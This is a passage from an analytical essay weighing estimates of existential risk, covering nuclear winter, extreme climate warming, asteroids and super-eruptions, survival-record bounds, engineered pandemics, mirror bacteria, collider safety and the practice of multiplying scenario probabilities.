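The 2020 study *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* may explain part of the disagreement. It modelled individual smoke plumes over different kinds of city. According to ZME Science's summary, the world would cool by 1 to 1.5 °C if dense city centres burned, and hardly at all if only suburbs did. Both earlier groups could therefore be roughly right about the places they modelled. Researchers would still need to find out what the buildings in Karachi or Delhi contain and how well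 those contents burn.

Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly do not. He argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that would look suicidal if severe cooling were likely. That is a good reason to want their work checked independently. But many of the academics also have a political stake, since they believe their findings discredit a first strike, and neither side's motives are evidence of how high the soot would rise.

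None of this rules out a significant effect on the climate from a larger war. Reisner's published simulations cover 100 small bombs. He estimated in 2019 that such an effect would require nuclear attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region, and a war between the United States and Russia could easily involve that many. However, his later simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago did not produce a firestorm.

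The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models, did not estimate the outcome of any of its scenarios, and was not asked to consider fallout. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires and for how societies would respond. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

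New studies often assume the disputed quantity, the amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) describes University of Exeter research on a nuclear war at the border between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers predict that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C in the first year, and Russia by as much as 5 °C in places, with disruption lasting about six years. But they started with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, so their predictions depend on that amount and are not evidence that a war would put it there.

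Brian Toon, one of the originators of the nuclear winter theory, still takes the gravest view. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford research centre's announcement of a lecture by him, gives death toll estimates ranging from zero to everyone on Earth. Toon thinks that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". He compares the effects to those of the dinosaur-killing asteroid, which wiped out about 75% of known species, though he describes the asteroid's effects as more extreme. The comparison is a reason to take human extinction seriously as a possibility. However, none of the studies above explains how cold and hunger would kill the last groups of survivors in places such as Australia and New Zealand, which is needed to show that extinction would happen.

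A large nuclear war could therefore kill billions of people, or perhaps hundreds of millions if Los Alamos is right about the soot. Critics are right that nobody has shown how such a war would lead directly to extinction. They have less reason to be confident about the years after it. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water, power and financial systems far from the fighting. Researchers have modelled such failures much less thoroughly than the war's effects on the weather.

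### How hot the planet could get

The National Academies note that the gradual warming of climate change gives people and other species time to adapt, while the sudden cold after a nuclear war would give them very little. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected that current policies would lead to warming of about 2.8 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. Greater warming brings worse droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease, and could kill many people without threatening humanity's survival.

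An extinction scenario requires far more warming than that. The warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide depends on climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows when the concentration doubles. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely range from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as 2.5 to 4 °C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least two in three, so the chance of a value outside the range could be as high as one in three.

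Each doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, called the climate sensitivity. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration in parts per million, the eventual warming is about S × log₂(C/280), where 280 is the pre-industrial level. This gives 2.5 to 4 °C at 560 parts per million and 5.5 to 9 °C at 1,300, which is about 2.2 doublings.

That second concentration matters because a 2019 modelling study by Schneider and colleagues found that stratocumulus clouds, the low sheets of cloud that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could break up at about 1,300 parts per million. Their loss would add another 8 °C. Given the range above, total warming would then be between 13 and 17 °C, about as large as the cooling that the worst nuclear winter would bring to farmland.

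Researchers cannot yet exclude this extreme, but it is remote. The carbon dioxide concentration today is about 430 parts per million and rising by 2 to 3 a year. Even at 3 a year, it would take nearly three centuries to reach 1,300. Thawing permafrost could speed up warming by releasing methane, and the planet could pass tipping points beyond which some changes continue by themselves. Schneider and colleagues stress how uncertain their result is.

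It's also unclear that such heat would kill everyone. It would probably drive people out of much of the tropics, with terrible loss of life. Humanity would go extinct only if the coldest inhabited regions also became unlivable or the people there could no longer feed themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and MacAskill both judged the direct risk of extinction to be very low.

Kareiva and Carranza, who reviewed the research in 2018, found growing scepticism that the loss of species threatens humanity's existence, although the collapse of ecosystems could deprive people of food, clean water and much else. They thought civilisation would survive barring something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

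### "Climate Endgame" and the case against Ord's number

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for research on the worst outcomes of climate change, including global catastrophe and human extinction. They argued that climate change could make other threats worse as well as doing harm directly.

The proposal for research is hard to fault. The cloud result shows that a single study can add 8 °C to a scenario, and a government would want to know whether that result is right. But a lack of research is not evidence that a danger is large. If few people have studied the worst cases, it is too early to be confident that the danger is either large or small.

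Thorstad, by contrast, argues that the risk estimates are too high. The first case study in his essays on exaggerated risks compares Ord's figure for climate change, 1 in 1,000, with a long review of climate risk by John Halstead, whose research MacAskill had also used. Ord's figure is a good one to challenge because he thought the direct danger was very low, so a reader may reasonably ask what supports even that estimate. Halstead also comes from the effective altruism movement, which makes the comparison hard to dismiss as hostility from outside. But comparing two writers from the same movement leaves out many climate scientists who are more worried than either.

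Ord can answer that his figure is a rounded judgement that allows for things nobody understands yet. That is a reasonable way to treat an unfamiliar hazard, but citing the figure as a finding of climate science gives it too much authority. No study described here shows how warming alone would kill everyone, and the direct risk could be ten or a hundred times smaller than Ord's figure without contradicting any of these studies' findings.

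The indirect risk could be larger. The strain of a hotter world might lead to wars over water, for example, or leave governments too overwhelmed to regulate dangerous technology. If that strain increased Ord's 17% total for all hazards by one hundredth of its value, it would add 0.17 percentage points, more than the 0.1% he gave to climate change. Nobody has measured the increase, and adaptation might keep it close to zero. The calculation also assumes that Ord's total is correct.

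## Whether natural hazards or engineered disease could end humanity

Ord gave asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He gave natural pandemics the same chance and engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance, more than 300 times higher. Geologists and astronomers know roughly how often most natural hazards strike, and our species has lived through at least 200,000 years of them. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered disease, so estimates of that risk depend much more on judgement.

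### Asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars

The table gives the average interval between events of each kind and the chance per century that the interval implies. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) compiled the figures for the two smaller sizes of asteroid and for super-eruptions in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. The figure for the largest asteroids comes from *When to worry about an asteroid impact* (Mehta and Stahl, 2022), and the last two rows come from ÓhÉigeartaigh.

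| Hazard | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs | about 100 million years | 1 in a million |
| Super-eruption | 17,000 years (an older estimate is 1.1 million) | 1 in 170 (or 1 in 11,000) |
| Flood basalt, a vast and very long outpouring of lava | 20 to 30 million years | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 |
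| Stellar explosion near Earth | 250 to 500 million years | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million |

Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids more than 1 km across and found none on course to hit Earth. Almost all of the risk for the coming century therefore comes from the other 5%, which lowers the estimate from the average of 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Ord's figure, which ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes, is 1 in 120,000.

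A 1 km asteroid would probably leave most of humanity alive, and some researchers doubt that it would cause a global catastrophe. A much larger one would throw up enough dust and sulphur to dim the sun and stunt plants everywhere, as soot might after a nuclear war. Ord thinks that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, about 10 km across, would threaten human extinction, but Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, thinks that safe places would remain.

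Salotti makes this point only in passing and relies on earlier studies for it, because his own analysis concerns an asteroid 100 km across. An impact of that size would boil the top 200 metres of the oceans and heat the planet by up to several hundred degrees. He calls human extinction after such an impact highly probable but not certain. No asteroid that large currently comes near Earth, and he puts the chance of a comet that large hitting in the next hundred years at about 1 in 450 billion.

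Super-eruptions are far more common than large impacts. Each throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, and its sulphur forms a haze in the stratosphere that cools the ground for months or years. If they really happen every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

The Toba eruption used to be the best evidence that a natural disaster had nearly wiped out our species. In 1998 one researcher linked it to a sharp fall in the human population, and a later climate model suggested that it had cooled the world by 8 to 17 °C. More recent findings suggest much milder effects. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites modelling in which inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4 °C, and archaeological evidence that people survived in India.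 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most other great apes show no population crash at the time. They concede that these records could miss a short disaster followed by a quick recovery.

The revised evidence supports the critics. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years on average, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes implies that about 1 in 60 super-eruptions would be an existential catastrophe. That is possible, but people with stone tools survived the worst eruption of the past 2 million years, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause extinction.

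The last two hazards in the table could be much deadlier. Flood basalts probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions, though each unfolded over hundreds of thousands of years. A stellar explosion near Earth could destroy much of the ozone layer, and Baum considers it the only known natural hazard that humanity today would have no hope of surviving. Both are so rare that they add almost nothing to the risk this century.

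### The bound from the survival record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use humanity's survival so far to estimate how dangerous nature could be from all causes together. This avoids relying on a list of hazards, which might leave one out.

Suppose that the chance of extinction from natural causes is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. The larger μ is, the luckier our ancestors must have been. To get an upper limit on μ, one decides how much luck is believable and solves the equation. If the limit is one-in-a-million luck over 200,000 years, the steps are:

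- e^(−200,000μ) = 0.000001
- 200,000μ = 13.8
- μ = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year

Any higher risk would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Ruling out any risk that would have made survival less likely than one in ten gives a stricter limit of 1 in 87,000. A longer record of survival also lowers the limit, as the table shows.

| Survival record | Yearly limit, one-in-a-million luck | Yearly limit, one-in-ten luck | The one-in-ten limit per century |
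|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, from older fossils in Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far below them. But the record of *Homo sapiens* alone cannot establish a natural risk as low as Ord's, because it is consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 870 per century, more than ten times his figure for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. Only the record of the whole genus brings the limit close to 1 in 10,000, and several species died out while the genus survived. Justifying a lower figure also requires evidence about how often particular hazards occur and how severe they are.

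One objection to this method is that only a species that has survived can do the calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to produce scientists, its scientists will always look back on a long and apparently safe past, however dangerous nature is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that in a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast. They imagine a species that typically dies out within 1,000 years and would take a million years, on average, to produce scientists. Nearly every such species would die out first, and the rare exceptions would produce scientists after about 1,000 years, when their species still had a short history. A history as long as ours is therefore still evidence of low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for survivorship changes the limits on that risk by less than a factor of two.

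The answer fails if scientists can appear only after a fixed time, because humanity's survival through the first 190,000 years or so would then provide no information about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This shows that cultural development was uneven, but it is weak evidence that scientists could have appeared much earlier.

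Their comparison with other animals is more convincing, because scientists can study an extinct mammal as easily as a living one. The highest estimate they cite from the fossil record implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 550,000 for a typical mammal species. Other human species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both results are well within the 200,000-year limits.

### Whether modern society is more fragile

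The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that this leaves out most of what matters. Asteroids may strike as often as they did before, but the harm from almost any natural disaster depends on the society it hits, and human society has changed greatly.

Solar storms are his clearest example. One disrupted the telegraph in 1859, and estimates of how often a storm of that size occurs range from once a century to once in 500 years. Such a storm would have harmed almost nobody for most of human history, but today it could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines, with losses in the trillions of dollars and recovery taking years. Even a small asteroid could be disastrous if a government mistook its explosion for a nuclear attack. Baum counted seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object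 from space prompted some kind of military reaction.

Baum is right that humanity's 200,000 years of survival is little evidence about the risk of collapse, since civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. His objection is weaker against the claim about extinction. He accepts that a larger and more widely spread population is harder to wipe out in some disasters, and he doesn't try to calculate whether the total risk has gone up or down. The studies he cites on solar storms don't predict a collapse, though none examined that question directly. Whether his objection affects existential risk therefore depends mostly on whether a collapsed society would recover.

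Baum also shows that a short record proves little. One rule of thumb estimates the yearly chance of something that has never happened as 1 divided by three times the number of years without it. For human extinction over 200,000 years, this gives 1 in 600,000. For a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when he wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. The second figure is higher only because the record is shorter, so it is not evidence that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than natural hazards.

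Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater, but they admit that the argument for this is much more speculative. To illustrate it, they take President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even, and assume, without offering evidence, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. That would put the risk of extinction in 1962 at 1 in 3,000 or more, at least four times their most cautious limit.

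### Natural pandemics

Disease is the best test of Baum's objection among natural hazards. He cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1% of the world's people has a 1.6% chance of starting in any given year, or about one every 60 years. Covid-19 passed the 0.1% threshold, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity.

Thousands of years ago, a disease that killed everyone in one valley might have died out there and left no trace for archaeologists. Today the same disease could cross the world by plane. Baum concludes that humanity's record of survival is consistent even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already calculated in 2019 that for natural disease to pose a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, or by 870 under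 their strictest limit. Air travel and crowded cities might account for part of such an increase, but medicine and public health reduce the risk.

ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work describing how it could happen. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, so the idea isn't absurd, but few of those species can have been as numerous or widespread as humans.

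Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, doubts even Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He argues that if Covid-19 had happened 10,000 times, with different luck each time, it would not have ended humanity once. That is surely true, but Ord's estimate has to cover every pandemic that nature might produce, including ones much deadlier than Covid. Thorstad is more persuasive when he asks Ord to explain how such a pandemic would destroy humanity's future.

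### Engineered disease

Ord's main argument about engineered disease is that biotechnology is becoming available to thousands or even millions of times more people, and that a few of them might want to cause a worldwide catastrophe. He makes this argument in an interview that Thorstad quotes at the start of his essay. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to develop a biological weapon and carried out local attacks with a nerve agent. Several states have also run large biological weapons programmes, although an international convention now bans them.

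ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who studied biological risks in 2017, called the likelihood of full human extinction caused mainly by a biological weapon or engineered agent "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is much higher, partly because it includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. But this difference in definition would explain most of the gap only if Ord thought collapse far more likely than extinction.

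In another essay in his series, Thorstad claims that experts widely consider existential risk from biology to be quite low this century. He bases this on a few groups of researchers, which is weak evidence for what a whole profession thinks. The better case against Ord's figure comes from what epidemiologists know about how diseases spread.

Infections spread through contact, and people on islands, in remote settlements and on ships at sea have little of it and can cut themselves off once they hear of an outbreak. Even in a well-connected population, an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes at random and nobody takes precautions, a disease that each early case passes to three others still misses about 6% of the population, which would be some 480 million people today.

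People take more precautions against deadlier diseases. They also differ in their genes and past infections, so some usually survive an illness that kills their neighbours. Even a disease that infected everyone and killed 99% of them would leave far more people than the species needs to survive.

Deadlier diseases often spread less, because someone who is dead or too ill to get out of bed usually infects fewer people than someone who feels well enough to go to work. Milder strains can therefore outcompete those that kill quickly.

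Advocates reply that all this evidence comes from diseases that nobody designed. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that engineered pathogens could be more dangerous than natural ones. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, however many people they kill, so it does not select for the worst disease that is biologically possible. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might try to get around the usual trade-off, or the protection that immunity and isolation normally give.

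The reply correctly shows that the history of natural epidemics cannot set an upper limit on the risk, but it falls far short of justifying an estimate of 1 in 30. An attacker would find it much easier to overcome one of these protections than all of them at once, and could not test the result on a whole population in advance. Ord's point about numbers is also limited. If a thousand times more people can make a dangerous pathogen, there will probably be many more attacks, but each attack is still very unlikely to kill everyone.

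It is easier to imagine disease causing civilisation to collapse than causing human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues that end in collapse. In one, an outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing. In the other, a disease spreads to most of humanity before anyone falls ill. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that extinction would require disease to combine with some other disaster. On this evidence, the critics have the stronger case about extinction by disease alone, but the risk of a pandemic far worse than Covid-19 remains serious.

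### The warning about mirror bacteria

Most of these objections might not apply to a mirror bacterium, a proposed organism that nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

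According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, early enthusiasts expected mirror organisms to be unable to interact with other life, which would make them a safe basis for a separate industrial biology. In December 2024, however, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. They thought that mirror bacteria could be built within 10 to 30 years.

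They worried that isolation from other life would protect the bacteria. Immune systems, and many of the predators and viruses that control ordinary bacteria, recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) quotes the group comparing the bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies. The bacteria might become established worldwide and repeatedly expose people, animals and plants to lethal infection.

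A disease that passes only between people dies out when it runs out of people to infect, and its victims' deaths slow its spread. The epidemiological objections are weaker for an organism that lives in soil and water, because it needs neither human contact nor living human hosts, and a remote island would be safe only until the organism arrived.

The warning is also hard to dismiss as alarmism from outsiders. ZME Science reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the signatories, stopped her own research on mirror cells. She and fellow signatory John Glass argued in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that creating mirror bacteria is not worth the risk. Giving up her own research suggests that she sincerely believes the warning, although she could still be wrong about the danger.

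Other specialists have questioned the prediction. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), one critic, Dr Perrin, thought the warning had said too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many existing drugs might help. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* partly supports the point about immunity. Mammals can make antibodies against some mirror-form molecules that ordinary bacteria already carry, so they would not be completely defenceless. But a more powerful kind of immune response probably could not start, and the paper considers it unwise to rely on the remaining defences.

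The reversed structure might also handicap mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they could use fewer nutrients, though the group that issued the warning argued that a sufficiently robust strain could still thrive. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) reports that, according to British scientific advisers, a mirror bacterium might evade immunity but be less able to infect ordinary cells.

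These questions are difficult to settle safely, because the decisive experiment would require actual mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer* recommends testing the reverse case instead. If ordinary bacteria grow poorly on mirror nutrients, for example, mirror bacteria would probably grow poorly in the wild. Until researchers have done much more of this work, nobody can responsibly quantify the danger. Nor has anyone shown that mirror bacteria would kill every group of people, although *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes the warning as one about an existential risk.

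There is more agreement about the remedy than about the danger. The proposed halt applies to mirror organisms that can reproduce, and the signatories want research on useful mirror molecules to continue, so caution would mean giving up little. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes possible benefits such as new drugs and materials, and *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes the discussion for focusing mostly on the dangers. But a good part of the medical benefit could come from the molecules alone.

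Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board was more concerned, concluding in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing because laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts. The magazine adds that making a whole mirror cell is still impossible.

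In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent the creation of mirror life anywhere in the world, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss the danger. Most of those involved would ban making a complete mirror organism, but they have not yet agreed on how early in the research to stop.

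## Risks that critics call implausible

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but biologists can say what one would be and how it might do harm. Several of the dangers on Bostrom's 2002 list are much stranger, and critics often call them implausible. They could mean any of four things:

- The mechanism conflicts with well-tested science.
- Nobody has specified a mechanism.
- The scenario needs many unlikely steps.
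- No evidence could count against it.

A conflict with well-tested science is usually enough to dismiss a risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes how a mechanism that breaks no known law can also be ruled out if it implies effects that people would almost certainly have noticed by now. Calling a risk unlikely or untestable is a weaker objection, because unlikely things sometimes happen and an untestable claim may still be true.

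### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists could check this danger because the proposed mechanism was specific.

The best-known calculation is in a 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, written a year after the first bomb test. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. They still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet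 on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

They admitted a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the oceans either. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. Even then, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the largest ever tested.

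People still repeat a figure of three in a million for the chance that the first test would destroy the world. It comes from a 1959 interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the risk had been any higher. Kent found no basis for this number in the 1946 report. The physicist Hans Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

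### Black holes and strange matter

Particle accelerators collide tiny pieces of matter at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, near New York, some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the worry spread through the media anyway. Some people similarly feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet.

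The main reply is that the Earth has survived natural collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's, caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with such energies had struck the planet since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were due to occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

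This argument has two gaps. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. The second gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, is that only survivors can calculate the risk from the fact that the Earth has survived, and the same problem affects humanity's own survival record.

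In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) closed both gaps for black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars. These would stop even a fast black hole, and if black holes had destroyed them, humanity would have survived to notice. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost instantly, but they assumed that it would not.

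The black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance beyond which gravity, made unusually strong by extra dimensions of space, returns to its familiar form. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see, some more than a billion years old. Because these ranges overlap, they cover every possible distance and leave no dangerous case.

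The case that colliders are safe is therefore strong, but physicists sometimes presented it badly. Brookhaven's safety review used the Moon's survival to calculate several upper limits on the risk from strangelets. It at first described one of these, about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent objected, though they still thought the theoretical arguments against strangelets were sufficient. An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't mean the risk is that high, but it is not reassuring when the whole planet is at stake.

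Vacuum decay is harder to rule out by observation. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might start a bubble of lower-energy space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. At that speed, nobody could see the bubble coming or see what it had already destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimated the risk from the Earth's age. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes happen to a given planet at most about once in a billion years, and that the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

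In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the argument contained a "fundamental error". A planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, unless the hazard could also have prevented it from forming. Kent is right about most of the hazards Tegmark and Bostrom listed. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not planets had formed there.

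### Nanomachines, aliens and simulations

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about self-replicating machines like those on Bostrom's list, a danger that people called "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that factories could build things molecule by molecule without self-replicating machines, and that such factories would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of grey goo had hampered debate and diverted attention from serious issues. Critics make the same complaint about talk of existential risk in general.

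The paper did not rule out runaway replicators. Drexler still thought that the laws of physics allowed them, although nobody could build one with the tools of the time. If manufacturers have no use for replicators, an accident becomes much less likely, but Bostrom was more worried about deliberate misuse. A more efficient way to run a factory would not deter someone who wanted to destroy the world. The better objection to that scenario is that nobody has a working design. Engineers would presumably have to make cruder replicators first, so there would probably be some warning.

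Nobody can say who hostile aliens would be, where they would come from or why they would arrive this century. Tegmark and Bostrom included robots that colonise space among the hazards covered by their limit of one catastrophe in a billion years, but Kent observed that such robots would probably go to existing planets rather than wait for new ones to form. The remaining limits, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's survival, would cover aliens who attack at random, but not aliens who respond to radio signals, because humans have sent those for little more than a century.

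The shutdown of a simulated universe is the clearest case of a risk that nobody can test. Bostrom takes it seriously because an advanced civilisation might run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, in which case most such people would be simulated. But a simulation could look exactly like a real universe until it stopped. Even a long history of survival would prove little, because the simulation's operators could have started it yesterday with false memories and fossils.

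Ord's table omits the risk that we live in a simulation that will be shut down. Evidence cannot rule this out, but the possibility gives no guidance on how to act. Without knowing what the simulation's operators want, people have no reason to think that any particular action would make a shutdown less likely rather than more likely.

### Multiplying the steps

Critics of a long scenario, such as one that ends in an AI takeover, often multiply the probabilities of its steps. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. This check is useful because a detailed story can seem more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable.

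However, the probability of each step must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other five has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is about 30%.

The strangelet scenario shows how much dependence between requirements can matter. Kent lists five: strange matter must be stable, it must be able to form negatively charged strangelets, the collider must be able to make them, a strangelet must survive being slowed down, and it must then set off a runaway reaction. He reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but that the last two would be plausible if those arguments were wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each requirement had a 10% chance and all five were independent, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000.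 If the last two each had an 80% chance when the first three were true, it would be about 1 in 1,600.

Links between steps can also make a scenario less likely. The simpler cosmic-ray arguments apply to a dangerous black hole unless it keeps its mass but loses its electric charge, since a charged one made by a cosmic ray would have stopped inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano point out that evaporation and the loss of charge depend on similar quantum effects. A theory that prevented one would probably prevent the other, so the required combination is less likely than multiplying the two separate probabilities suggests.

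There may also be several routes to the same disaster. Ten independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance, would together give about a 15% chance of disaster, so a critic can show that one route is unlikely without showing that the disaster is unlikely.

The method is also easy to abuse. Someone could split each of the six steps in two, give all twelve a 50% chance, and get 1 in 4,096 without any new evidence. But if a 50% step consists of two equally likely parts, each part has a chance of about 71%, and the total is still 1.6%. The number of steps is therefore of little use without evidence for the probability of each one.

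Small chances of error also add up in long arguments for safety. One analysis put the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

### When the calculation may be wrong

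Ord and colleagues argue that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has really calculated the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the full risk, one must add the chance of disaster if it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

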